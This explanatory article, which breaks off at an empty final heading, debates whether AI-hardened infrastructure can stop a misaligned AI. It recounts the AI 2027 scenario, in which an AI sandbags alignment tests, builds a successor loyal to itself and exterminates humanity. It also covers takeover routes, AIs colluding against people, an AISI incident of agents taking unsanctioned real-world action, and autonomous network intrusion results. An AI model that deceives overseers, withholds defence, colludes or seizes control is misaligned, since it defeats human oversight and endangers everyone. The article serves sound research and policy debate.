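# Whether AI-driven hardening of infrastructure can outpace the attack surface open to misaligned AI

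## What the dispute is about

An AI system that is good at finding security flaws can help the people who run software fix them, and can help intruders break in. Technologists, AI researchers and security agencies disagree about which effect will be larger, especially when the intruder is itself an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Some hold that AI will let defenders close flaws, prove code correct and secure networks so quickly that such a system would find little left to attack. Others reply that many ways of gaining power involve no software flaw, and that many flaws will go unfixed anyway.

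### The basic terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Pursues" here means that the system steadily steers events towards some result, and implies nothing about feelings. A takeover occurs when an AI system gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse. An AI that empties bank accounts or stops a hospital's computers for a week has done serious harm without taking over. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies cyberattacks as malicious use by people and loss of control as a malfunction of AI. The dispute over hardening falls under both categories.

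The attack surface is every point at which an attacker could gain access, influence or resources. Security engineers usually apply the term to computers, such as a login page that anyone on the internet can reach. In an argument about AI takeover, it also has to include people and institutions, such as a clerk who approves payments, a laboratory that accepts orders by email, or a committee that decides whether to keep an AI system running. Some of the disagreement is about how much the term should cover, since it is much easier to be hopeful about securing software than about securing people.

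Hardening means removing or closing points of attack before anyone uses them. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre describes a basic form in which an organisation lists its systems, finds out which ones can be reached from the internet, and reduces that number, paying special attention to administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, grids and factories). In the same guidance, the centre tells organisations to assume an attacker will get in anyway and to prepare for it. That preparation supports resilience, the ability to keep working during a successful attack and to recover afterwards.

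### Why the level of defence matters

How capable a misaligned AI must be to be dangerous depends partly on how well defended the world is. A system that could cripple a country whose power companies run unpatched software might be a nuisance in a country that had replaced that software. Hardening therefore raises the level of capability at which a failure of alignment becomes a catastrophe. For this reason, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, calls that level a "knob" that society can turn.

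Hardening infrastructure does not always make a takeover harder. Suppose each step an attacker must take has a difficulty score. A route to takeover is about as hard as its hardest step, and the world is about as hard to take over as its easiest route. If the best route through software scores 9 and the best route through persuasion scores 6, raising the software score to 20 changes nothing. But if every route must pass through the same step, such as control of factories, hardening that step protects against all of them. This is a simplification, since real attacks have odds of success rather than scores, but it helps explain why the two sides often talk past each other. Pessimists tend to point to a route that stays open, while optimists tend to point to a step that no route can avoid.

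Defence is also uneven. In its assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. An attacker who can choose targets can go after the more vulnerable systems, however strong defences are on average.

### The life of a software flaw

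In an invented example, a company sells a file-sharing program, and a hospital runs it on a server that people can reach over the internet. Years ago, a programmer forgot to make the program check who is asking for a file. That error is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use.

Discovery happens when a person or an AI tool notices the error. The developer then validates the flaw, often by building an exploit (a working method of using it), because a lot of suspicious-looking code turns out to be harmless. Next, the developer writes, tests and releases a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The hospital remains unprotected until its staff hear about the patch, check that it does not break anything else, and find an hour when the server can go down to install it. The process from a reported flaw to a fix installed on the affected systems is called remediation.

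Attackers work at the same time as defenders. They may find a flaw on their own, or wait for the patch and compare the old program with the new one to see where the error was. Better tools help attackers too, and New Zealand's NCSC points out in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that AI flaw-finding helps both software developers and malicious actors.

The exposure window is the time between when an attacker could first use a flaw and when the fix is installed. For example, a software company might learn of a flaw on day 0 and ship a patch on day 10. If an attacker who studies the patch has an exploit by day 12 and a hospital installs the patch on day 40, the window is 28 days. If everyone has AI, the company might ship the patch on day 1 and the attacker might have an exploit the same day. The hospital still needs 30 days to install the patch, so it finishes on day 31 and the window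 is 30 days. That is two days longer than before, even though the company shipped the patch ten times faster.

If the attacker had instead found the flaw independently, 60 days before the company did, the faster patch would cut the window from 100 days to 91. If an AI tool finds the error before the company releases the program, there is no window, which is the result optimists have in mind. For end-of-life software that is still in use but no longer fixed by its makers, the window never closes. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, now wants organisations to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours, and to take offline any old system they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

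### The "race" ending of AI 2027

Both sides test their arguments on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings that branch from one decision. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control. The "race" ending goes as follows.

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about fifty times faster. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and it now seeks knowledge and influence for itself. Researchers gather circumstantial evidence of this, such as Agent-4 doing better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been secretly doing them badly. But a Chinese rival is two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using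 Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

Agent-5 then gains influence by giving excellent advice and lobbying well, and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and the military. During 2028 the United States and China let their AI systems direct the building of robot factories in special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace deal under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Humans believe Consensus-1 serves humanity, but it actually serves a bargain between the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and hunts down most of the rest with drones.

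In AI 2027, the AI takes control with surprisingly little hacking, mainly through trust, delegated authority and factories that humans pay for. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still be plausible if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. So perfect patching alone would not prevent the takeover. People who put their hopes in defence ask why the humans' protections improve so little in the scenario while the attacker's powers multiply.

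The scenario's writers described it as a best guess, much less grounded beyond 2026, and thought that progress might run up to five times slower or faster. Its assumption of a single dominant company is also dated. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a follow-up scenario, gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Close rivals might give defenders AI systems nearly as strong as the attacker's, but those systems might also recognise the plot and join it, as the Chinese system does in the original scenario's race ending.

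### How a misaligned AI differs from a criminal with an AI tool

A criminal and a misaligned AI could use the same exploit on the same server, and hardening that server stops both, but the two threats have few other similarities.

One difference between a misaligned AI and criminals using AI is how many copies each can run. Even before Agent-4, the scenario includes a system that is slightly worse than the best human hackers but still a strategic weapon, because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Criminals can run many copies too, but they have to pay for the computing power and direct the work. A misaligned AI inside its developer's data centre might already have the computing power and be able to direct the work itself.

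Criminals and misaligned AI also differ in patience. Criminals have reason to act quickly, because they want to be paid and stolen access loses value once somebody notices it. Consensus-1 waits unusually long by human standards, because every extra year of consolidation improves its chances. Getting caught is also riskier for an AI, since developers who catch one copy of a system may switch off all of them, while a gang can lose a member and carry on. A long wait gives defenders time to close flaws, but it also gives the AI time to collect access and goodwill.

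The most serious problem for the case for hardening is that the misaligned AI may be the one doing it. In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity because it is so skilled at it. Any organisation that hardens itself with AI shows that AI its source code and network layout, and installs the patches it writes. If the AI is misaligned, the hardening has added to the attack surface. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so testing the AI beforehand may not reveal the problem.

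Small cases of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes already exist. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The test was deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. An agent overstepping during a test still falls far short of Agent-4's concealed plan, and there is little evidence on how one might lead to the other.

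### What AI can do in cyber operations at the end of 2026

In controlled tests, the strongest models can now break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research division's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026); the five hours reported in some headlines was its fastest run. The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards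 were off, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attacks, one Windows protection was disabled, the patches dated from before September, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal servers from the start. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, though he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British ones unaided.

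AI models' cyber abilities have advanced faster than AISI expected. As recently as April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was reported as the first model to complete an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. AISI also tracks the length of cyber task, measured against human experts, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The next models beat even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The ability will not stay with a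 few companies, since AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

All of these measure attack. The Zero Energy network did not patch itself or counter the attack, so the result shows little about what the same models could do for a defender.

### Where the two sides part

A commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to whatever those tools do not cover, such as insiders and operations against physical equipment. Much of the dispute is about how large that remainder is and how fast it can shrink. The points of disagreement are these:

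1. Whether AI finds and fixes software flaws faster than it turns them into working attacks.
2. Whether AI can write code without exploitable flaws, and prove it, for more than small and carefully chosen programs.
3. How long a finished fix takes to reach the machines that need it, and how much of that delay AI can remove.
4. How quickly operators can secure pumps, power grids and factories.
5. Whether AI-driven defences will spread faster than earlier security technologies did.
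6. Whether firms and states will pay for enough security when much of the damage from a breach falls on others.
7. How far a misaligned AI could get by persuading and deceiving people.
8. Whether it could hire people, laboratories and factories to do its physical work.
9. Whether it could get money and move it without being stopped.
10. Whether defenders can detect an attack that has succeeded, and recover before the loss of control becomes permanent.

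## The case that hardening can keep ahead

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin takes the scenario's misaligned AI as given and disputes the last step, in which it quickly and easily wipes out humanity. He sets aside when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default.

Buterin's main complaint is that only one side gets stronger in the scenario. It forecasts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the ending where nearly everyone dies. Buterin thinks a civilisation capable of this could also protect itself far better than the world of 2025 could. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. This assumes that the second-strongest AI works for people, and much of the dispute is about whether it would.

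### Where the argument comes from

Buterin had been making a version of this case since November 2023, when he published the essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has mostly made life better, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He argued that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

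Buterin includes decentralisation because he fears that a government or company strong enough to protect everyone from AI could also rule everyone. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so let it keep a loose, liberal form of government. He hopes technology can do the same for other places.

The 2023 essay also offered evidence from computer security. Anyone who can break into the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Thieves have taken a lot, but most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. This suggests that careful engineering can protect a very large prize from human attackers. It is weaker evidence that engineering can stop AI attackers, or protect a hospital with a small IT budget.

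In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said critics often object that d/acc would be fine with fifty years to prepare, but we might have only five. He replied that his own estimates ran from five years to five hundred, so it made sense to work across the whole range. People who want to delay AI can also use a list of defences to see what the extra time would be for.

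In January 2025, Buterin conceded more to the objection. His essay *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) called it the most compelling argument against his position and proposed ways to slow AI down. He first suggested making the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks for a catastrophe legally liable, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips might, for example, stop working unless several international bodies signed a fresh permission every week. He thought one year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. So the leading advocate of defence does not expect defence to win at every speed of AI progress.

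### Why software might end up favouring defenders

Buterin thinks the insecurity of today's software is a passing stage. He disagrees with a common view among security professionals that real security is a lost cause, and that the best anyone can do is patch quickly and keep a private stock of flaws to deter attackers. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagined a perfect bug-finder that anyone could download. Attackers would have it too, but developers see the code first and would run the tool automatically on each new version, so the bugs would be gone before the program reached the public.

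Defenders are less secure if bug-finding tools are very good but not close to exhaustive. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, the developer's tool finds 99% of them, and the attacker's tool is equally good. If the two tools miss flaws independently, the attacker will find about ten that the developer overlooked, and may need only one. If both tools have the same blind spots, the attacker finds none. Buterin's endgame therefore requires more than equal tools. Either the tools must be close to exhaustive, or the attacker's must miss what the developer's misses. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, which is one reason he wants such tools to be openly available.

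Buterin expects some bugs to survive even then. Some arise because people's intentions are complicated, and a program can meet its specification without doing what anybody wanted. Others will survive in software where security matters little, because companies will use better tools to write more features. He argues that neither exception covers the systems an attacker would need for a takeover, because whether an outsider can get full control of "the thing keeping us alive" is a fairly clear question and people would care a great deal about the answer.

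His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He shows a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but an AI research tool compiled the figures, and they apply only to code built with top-quality security techniques, which most code does not get. He also points to the spread of sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed compartment so that a flaw in it exposes less of the machine. He admits he is more optimistic than the mainstream among very capable security people.

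The better argument does not depend on the trend. *AI 2027* describes a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than humans. Buterin says that if they could not write code without this sort of flaw, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes, and if they could, the same ability would be available for defence. This does not settle who would have the AI or whether anyone would install the better code. Buterin adds that hardware will need a similar overhaul, with manufacturers producing critical chips in a way that lets others verify them.

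### Three preconditions

Good defences on their own would protect only a small community of enthusiasts. To protect whole populations, *My response to AI 2027* sets three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including defence against disease and drones, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI cannot hack the defences of all the other countries, cities or security zones and disable them immediately.
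- The leading AI does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

Buterin thinks local control could either strengthen or weaken. AI will force countries to reorganise their police, whether they have national commands or local forces. Governments might "get lazy" and all depend on Palantir, the American data-analysis company, or they might combine locally developed and open-source systems. He thinks people still have time to choose well.

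The condition about hacking is easier for defenders to meet than it first appears, because the attacker has to break every zone's defences at once. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of breaking into any given zone. If ten zones have independent defences, the chance that all ten fall is about 35%. With thirty zones it is about 4%. But if all thirty run the same software, one flaw may open all of them, which would put the chance back at 90%. Variety in defences matters a lot, perhaps as much as their quality, and an efficient market tends to reduce it because buyers converge on the best product. If every country asked the same AI to harden its systems, they might all end up with the same hidden weakness.

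### An adviser on the user's side

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin in 2024, suggested that defence might do well when machines attack other machines but badly when they attack people. Engineers cannot remove a person's weaknesses by rewriting them, as they can with a program. Buterin replied that people should interact with the world through software that protects them.

Cryptocurrency wallets already do a simple version of this. MetaMask blocks websites on a list of known scams. Rabby warns users when they are about to pay an address they have never dealt with, and simulates transactions to show their likely effects before users approve them. Buterin wanted AI to take over this role. He also thought that because the makers of an application often profit from exploiting its users, the protector would have to come from a business that depends on users' long-term satisfaction, so that it could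 act like their defence lawyer.

By 2025 he had turned this into a proposal against superhuman persuasion. Each person would have a loyal AI on their own device that checks what they read for manipulation. This AI would be only slightly less intelligent than the one trying to persuade them. His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours on the phone itself. He also wants a more fragmented media landscape, so that no single channel reaches everyone.

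Nobody knows whether a somewhat weaker AI can reliably spot manipulation by a stronger one. It might, because pointing out a trick is often easier than inventing it. But a persuader that tells the truth selectively may leave nothing obvious to point out. Buterin accepts that universal adoption would be very hard on a short timeline, but thinks it may be enough to equip the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

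An adviser that people trust completely would bring its own danger. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), an interview from May 2026, discusses the risks of relying too much on AI and "sanctuary technology", systems that offer safety and coordination without removing people's freedom or agency.

### Deterrence, and armour for the sheep

Defences do not have to be perfect to prevent an attack. Buterin estimates that cleaner air, quick testing and stronger immunity could together cut disease transmission by a factor of ten or twenty, and he still thinks an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But he argues that an AI already in a powerful position has something to lose, so knowing that an attack would probably fail at least in part may be enough to deter it.

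Imperfect defences could deter an AI that expects to do well without attacking. Suppose an AI expects to get 90% of what it wants by leaving humans alone, while a successful attack would give it everything and a failed one nothing. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%, so defences that stop one attack in five would be enough to deter it. They would not deter an AI that expects to get only 30% without attacking, perhaps because its developers plan to replace it.

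Deterrence can also wear off, since a patient AI could wait until its odds improve, as the AI in the race ending does.

In the discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that reality would probably be messier than the clean strike in the AI 2027 scenario, and that a rival friendly AI could foil any particular method of attack. He still thought that a deceptive superintelligence trusted by its developer and the US government would have both greater skill and a stronger position.

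Buterin prefers passive protection, and his general rule is that defence should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Hunting wolves means finding and stopping dangerous actors everywhere, which some people think would require one dominant power with universal surveillance. Buterin objects that without such a power, countries that arm themselves to hunt threats will look threatening to each other. A powerful AI could also take over a system of surveillance and force and use it for attack, while it would gain much less by taking over a building's air filters.

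Kokotajlo disagreed with this rule more than with anything else on Buterin's list of policy implications. He would also rather armour the sheep where possible, but he argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He wanted to decide case by case, and he thought the safest strategy for superintelligence was to make sure the most powerful AIs at any moment were aligned.

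### Christiano and Karnofsky

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, made a related argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the first sufficiently powerful misaligned AI to kill everyone, possibly with an invention far ahead of human science, such as advanced nanotechnology. Christiano argued that by the time an AI can decisively overpower humanity in this way, other AI systems will either have killed people by more boring means or have radically advanced human research.

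On this view, defenders may not need an equally strong AI on the day of the attack, because weaker systems will already have given them better tools. The argument depends on AI improving gradually enough to leave some time between useful systems and decisive ones, and on people using the research. A vaccine design or a secure operating system protects nobody until someone manufactures or installs it. Half of Christiano's claim is also not reassuring, since the "more boring means" would be just as deadly.

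In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed "defensive deployment", in which cautious developers deploy AI systems as soon as they can do so safely, to help contain the dangerous systems that less cautious developers may build. If they move too slowly, someone reckless will build a dangerous system first, but if they move too fast, they may release one themselves. Buterin would distribute defensive tools more widely than a few careful companies, because he worries about what happens if a careful company turns out to have been wrong.

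### What has to be true

Buterin says defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead and nobody else at least roughly keeps up. He therefore thinks a race to give one "good" developer a commanding lead could make everyone less safe, and he opposes treating open models as simply bad. Kokotajlo agreed with him on open models and on the danger of aiming for one dominant AI.

Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the frontier, even while AI was rapidly improving itself, and he feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario assumed rivals only a month behind, but AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so tools that any defender can download may be too weak by Kokotajlo's standard. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months might be fine, since the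 physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build. I think his argument is stronger for a takeover that needs factories than for one that works through computers or political influence.

 

Small leads may also grow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin himself doubted that rival AIs would stay level. The ratio between systems stays constant if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but the leader pulls away if a system's growth rate rises with its capability. In the simplest model of that kind, a 10% head start becomes a 22% lead halfway to the time when the weaker system's capability would become infinite, and an elevenfold lead nine-tenths of the way there. A sudden breakthrough would be even worse for whoever was behind.

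Someone also has to build AI tools that are loyal to the people they defend. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no trustworthy advisers. He expected that making a system safe would set a company back by more than three months, which would put the friendly AI outside his own margin. Davidson was more hopeful that developers could catch an AI that was holding back on defence. They could ask it for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own fifty, and look for good ideas that the AI had left out, though he thought a company was unlikely to go to that much trouble. Kokotajlo doubted that the comparison would settle anything, since experts disagree about priorities and an AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

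The remaining assumption is that there is enough time to harden, and Buterin agrees with many of his opponents that more time would be better. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his arguments grow stronger the later it arrives. He would rather see superintelligence in ten years than in three, and in thirty than in ten. He grants that many of his countermeasures could not realistically be deployed quickly today, and says they assume a world that already has the scenario's technology. He calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as though they were near-certain. To slow the riskiest work, he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware that does not exempt military-adjacent projects, which he considers the main source of danger.

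## The case that too much stays open

Pessimists can accept much of what Buterin says about defence. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival friendly AI could foil any particular method of attack, but he doubted that such a rival would still be independent by then, or close enough behind the leader to matter. Other pessimists argue that because an attacker needs only one route to takeover, defenders have to close every route, including those nobody has thought of.

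### One way in

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), will kill everyone. He claims that a powerful enough AI needs only one moderately fast channel to the outside world to build up overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. In his usual example, the AI uses an internet connection to order from ordinary commercial suppliers and gets an unwitting person to help it make the first pieces of a new technology. It never has to break into a power station, so a perfectly defended grid would not slow it down.

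Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call the general version the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defence fails however good it is elsewhere. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to tell whether any one domain is enough. Barten and Martin list hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and new science among the candidates, and say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in one of them to take over.

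Buterin's reply to AI 2027 argued that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion were each far from certain to work. The AI researcher Abram Demski, commenting in the same thread as Kokotajlo, objected that a superintelligence would probably choose a mechanism better than any plan people could come up with, so refuting a list of plans proves little. Yudkowsky similarly argues that thirteenth-century engineers could study the full design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they did not know. He thinks people today are about as ignorant of human minds.

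This argument is hard to test, because closing a known route is never evidence against a claim about unlisted ones. But Yudkowsky also concedes that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. If so, the room for surprise depends on how complicated the domain is, and much hardening simplifies the domain by making programs smaller and letting outsiders reach fewer machines. The argument is therefore weakest for computer systems that engineers have deliberately simplified, and much stronger for people and markets, which nobody can simplify in the same way.

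### Four routes, with numbers

Suppose there are four routes to takeover, and defenders have an 80% chance of closing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that they close all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. So the AI will probably find an open route, even though the defenders did well on each one. To have a 90% chance of closing all four, they would need about a 97% chance on each. Demski's point lowers the odds further. If there is also a fifth route that nobody thought to defend, and it happens to be closed half the time, 0.41 falls to 0.20. These probabilities are invented, but they show why good defences in one area don't reassure pessimists.

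The outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% because so many things have to go right. Developers need time to solve alignment, their organisations have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and governments must not get in the way. He accepted that these conditions are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one such problem can probably solve others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances.

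Suppose humanity is competent in half of all possible futures and closes each route with probability 0.95, while in the other half it manages only 0.65. The average for each route is still 0.8, but the chance of closing all four is 0.50, compared with 0.41 if the routes were independent. If the routes are either all closed or all open, the chance is 0.80. Soares took little comfort from this, because he thinks we already know which kind of world we live in. In the less competent half of the example, the chance is only 0.18.

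Correlation can also be negative. If money spent on closing one route comes out of the budget for another, defenders may keep leaving some route open. In the extreme case, where at most one route is open at a time, the chance that all four are closed is only 0.20.

Defenders do much better if a takeover needs several steps in sequence, such as gaining access, then money, then factories, then military superiority, because blocking any one step stops it. With the same 80% chance of blocking each step, and independent outcomes, the AI gets through all four about once in 625 attempts. Shared weakness hurts the defenders here, because defenders who fail to block one step will probably fail to block the others. The table gives the AI's chance of finding a way through.

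| What a takeover needs | Independent outcomes | Half the futures competent | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four routes | 59% | 50% | 20% |
| All four steps in sequence | 0.16% | 0.75% | 20% |

Real takeovers might fall between the two rows. For example, if the AI has four separate routes of two steps each, and all outcomes are independent, its chance is about 15%. AI 2027 describes something close to a chain, since Agent-5 needs trust before it gets factories and factories before it has an army. Yudkowsky's AI has a much shorter path because it invents a technology that makes most of the steps unnecessary. Much of the disagreement about hardening is about which of these stories is more realistic.

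The 59% also applies only if the AI knows which route is open. If it has to guess, and a failed attempt gets it switched off, its chance with four independent routes is only 20%. A very capable AI might find out quietly before it acts, and Yudkowsky argues that people cannot foresee all the options such a system considers. Defenders therefore benefit from detecting scouting as well as attacks. Waiting also helps the AI. Even if every route is closed in 95% of years, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of ten years without an opening is only 60%.

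### Who is left to defend

Kokotajlo thinks a world could cure ageing and still be unable to protect itself. In the race ending he imagines, the leading companies and their AIs spend 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. Amazing technologies still appear, but nearly all of them come from two centres of power working towards misaligned goals. Academics or a small company might learn how to make a trustworthy AI that year, but the leading AI could slow them down with regulation and distractions. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to test an AI's alignment. An AI that was only somewhat superhuman might struggle to stop them.

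According to Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), some risks are reasons to restrict the strongest models to governments and trusted parties, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI widely. Neither extreme looks likely to go well. Restricting access leaves fewer independent defenders to harden infrastructure, but wide access means more developers who could make a dangerous mistake. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

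Kokotajlo feared a six-month lag because the leading AI might think of a strategy its rival had missed, or sabotage the rival's countermeasures. How much the lag matters depends on how long the takeover takes, as Davidson's reply implied. If a takeover requires three years of factory building, a defender six months behind still has most of that time to respond, but it has none if the takeover takes a few weeks. A six-month lag also means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which would make the leader's tasks about 2.4 times as long as the defender's. If AI research automated itself and the doubling time fell to one month, they would be 64 times as long.

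Even successful hardening might only postpone defeat. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's preconditions could prevent an instant and total victory, but he did not think they would win a war. If France's power grid resisted every hacking attempt, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the American and Chinese economies combined. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that Buterin's first condition is meant to rule out a single AI-controlled military. He doubted that police forces could match a national army, but suggested that governments might buy AI from several companies so that different units would run different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but expected it not to, because it would slow the race with China and because American leaders would already trust the leading AI.

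The AI that defenders rely on might also be misaligned. Demski noted that in AI 2027 all the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could fail to deliver any defence that mattered or deliver a poor version. He doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would help much, since they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Davidson thought people might catch an AI that held back and could then train it to stop, perhaps removing the misalignment as well.

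Kokotajlo answered that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would be pioneering better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory for everyone. He did not think they were, yet few people take this as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus that they obviously should. He expected an AI that neglected defence to escape suspicion in the same way. Finnveden objected that employees have far more power over their AI than a few charities have over OpenAI, so a fairer comparison would be OpenAI facing the US government and most of civil society at once. Kokotajlo agreed for a company where everyone distrusts the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it and where a few junior staff are worried.

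### Whether one AI might side with people

Buterin's case depends on rival AIs staying rivals. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would instead cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He reasons that they could examine each other's code and make commitments that the others could check, while people could not take part because they cannot reason reliably about such code.

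A commenter called GideonF, answering Finnveden in the Kokotajlo thread, thought this was far from obvious. One misaligned AI out of three might do better by allying with people against the other two in return for, say, 80% of all future resources than by splitting them three ways. If the other AIs are certain to win and keep their word, it gets a third by staying with them, so the human offer is better if the AI thinks it has more than about a 42% chance of receiving the 80%. In Yudkowsky's case of twenty AIs, an equal share is 5%, so the threshold falls to about 6%. By this simple reckoning, it is easier to tempt members away from larger coalitions.

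Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful and rig any tools it gave them for verifying its promises. Davidson was more optimistic because people can offer contracts backed by legal institutions, whereas an AI plotting a coup plans to lie and break the law, so its fellow plotters have reason to doubt it. An AI that wants limited resources might also accept a modest payment. Finnveden mainly doubted that people would make a credible offer at all. He put the chance below half even if such an offer would work, and Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to pursue useful deals while people might not.

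They also disagreed about whether one AI could expose the others. Davidson suggested that it could do so with evidence people could understand, such as evidence that another AI had tried to copy itself out of the developer's computers. Finnveden thought that beyond some level of capability people could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson granted that careful plotters might choose plans too complicated to expose, but argued that avoiding simpler plans would still rule out some of their options.

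In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen thinks Yudkowsky is probably right about cooperation between AIs but does not find the argument very persuasive. He prefers to point out that an AI guarding a house cannot just wait for an attack, because the attacker can start by cutting off the electricity, so a friendly AI that does nothing until something happens may already have lost.

### Defences that nobody builds

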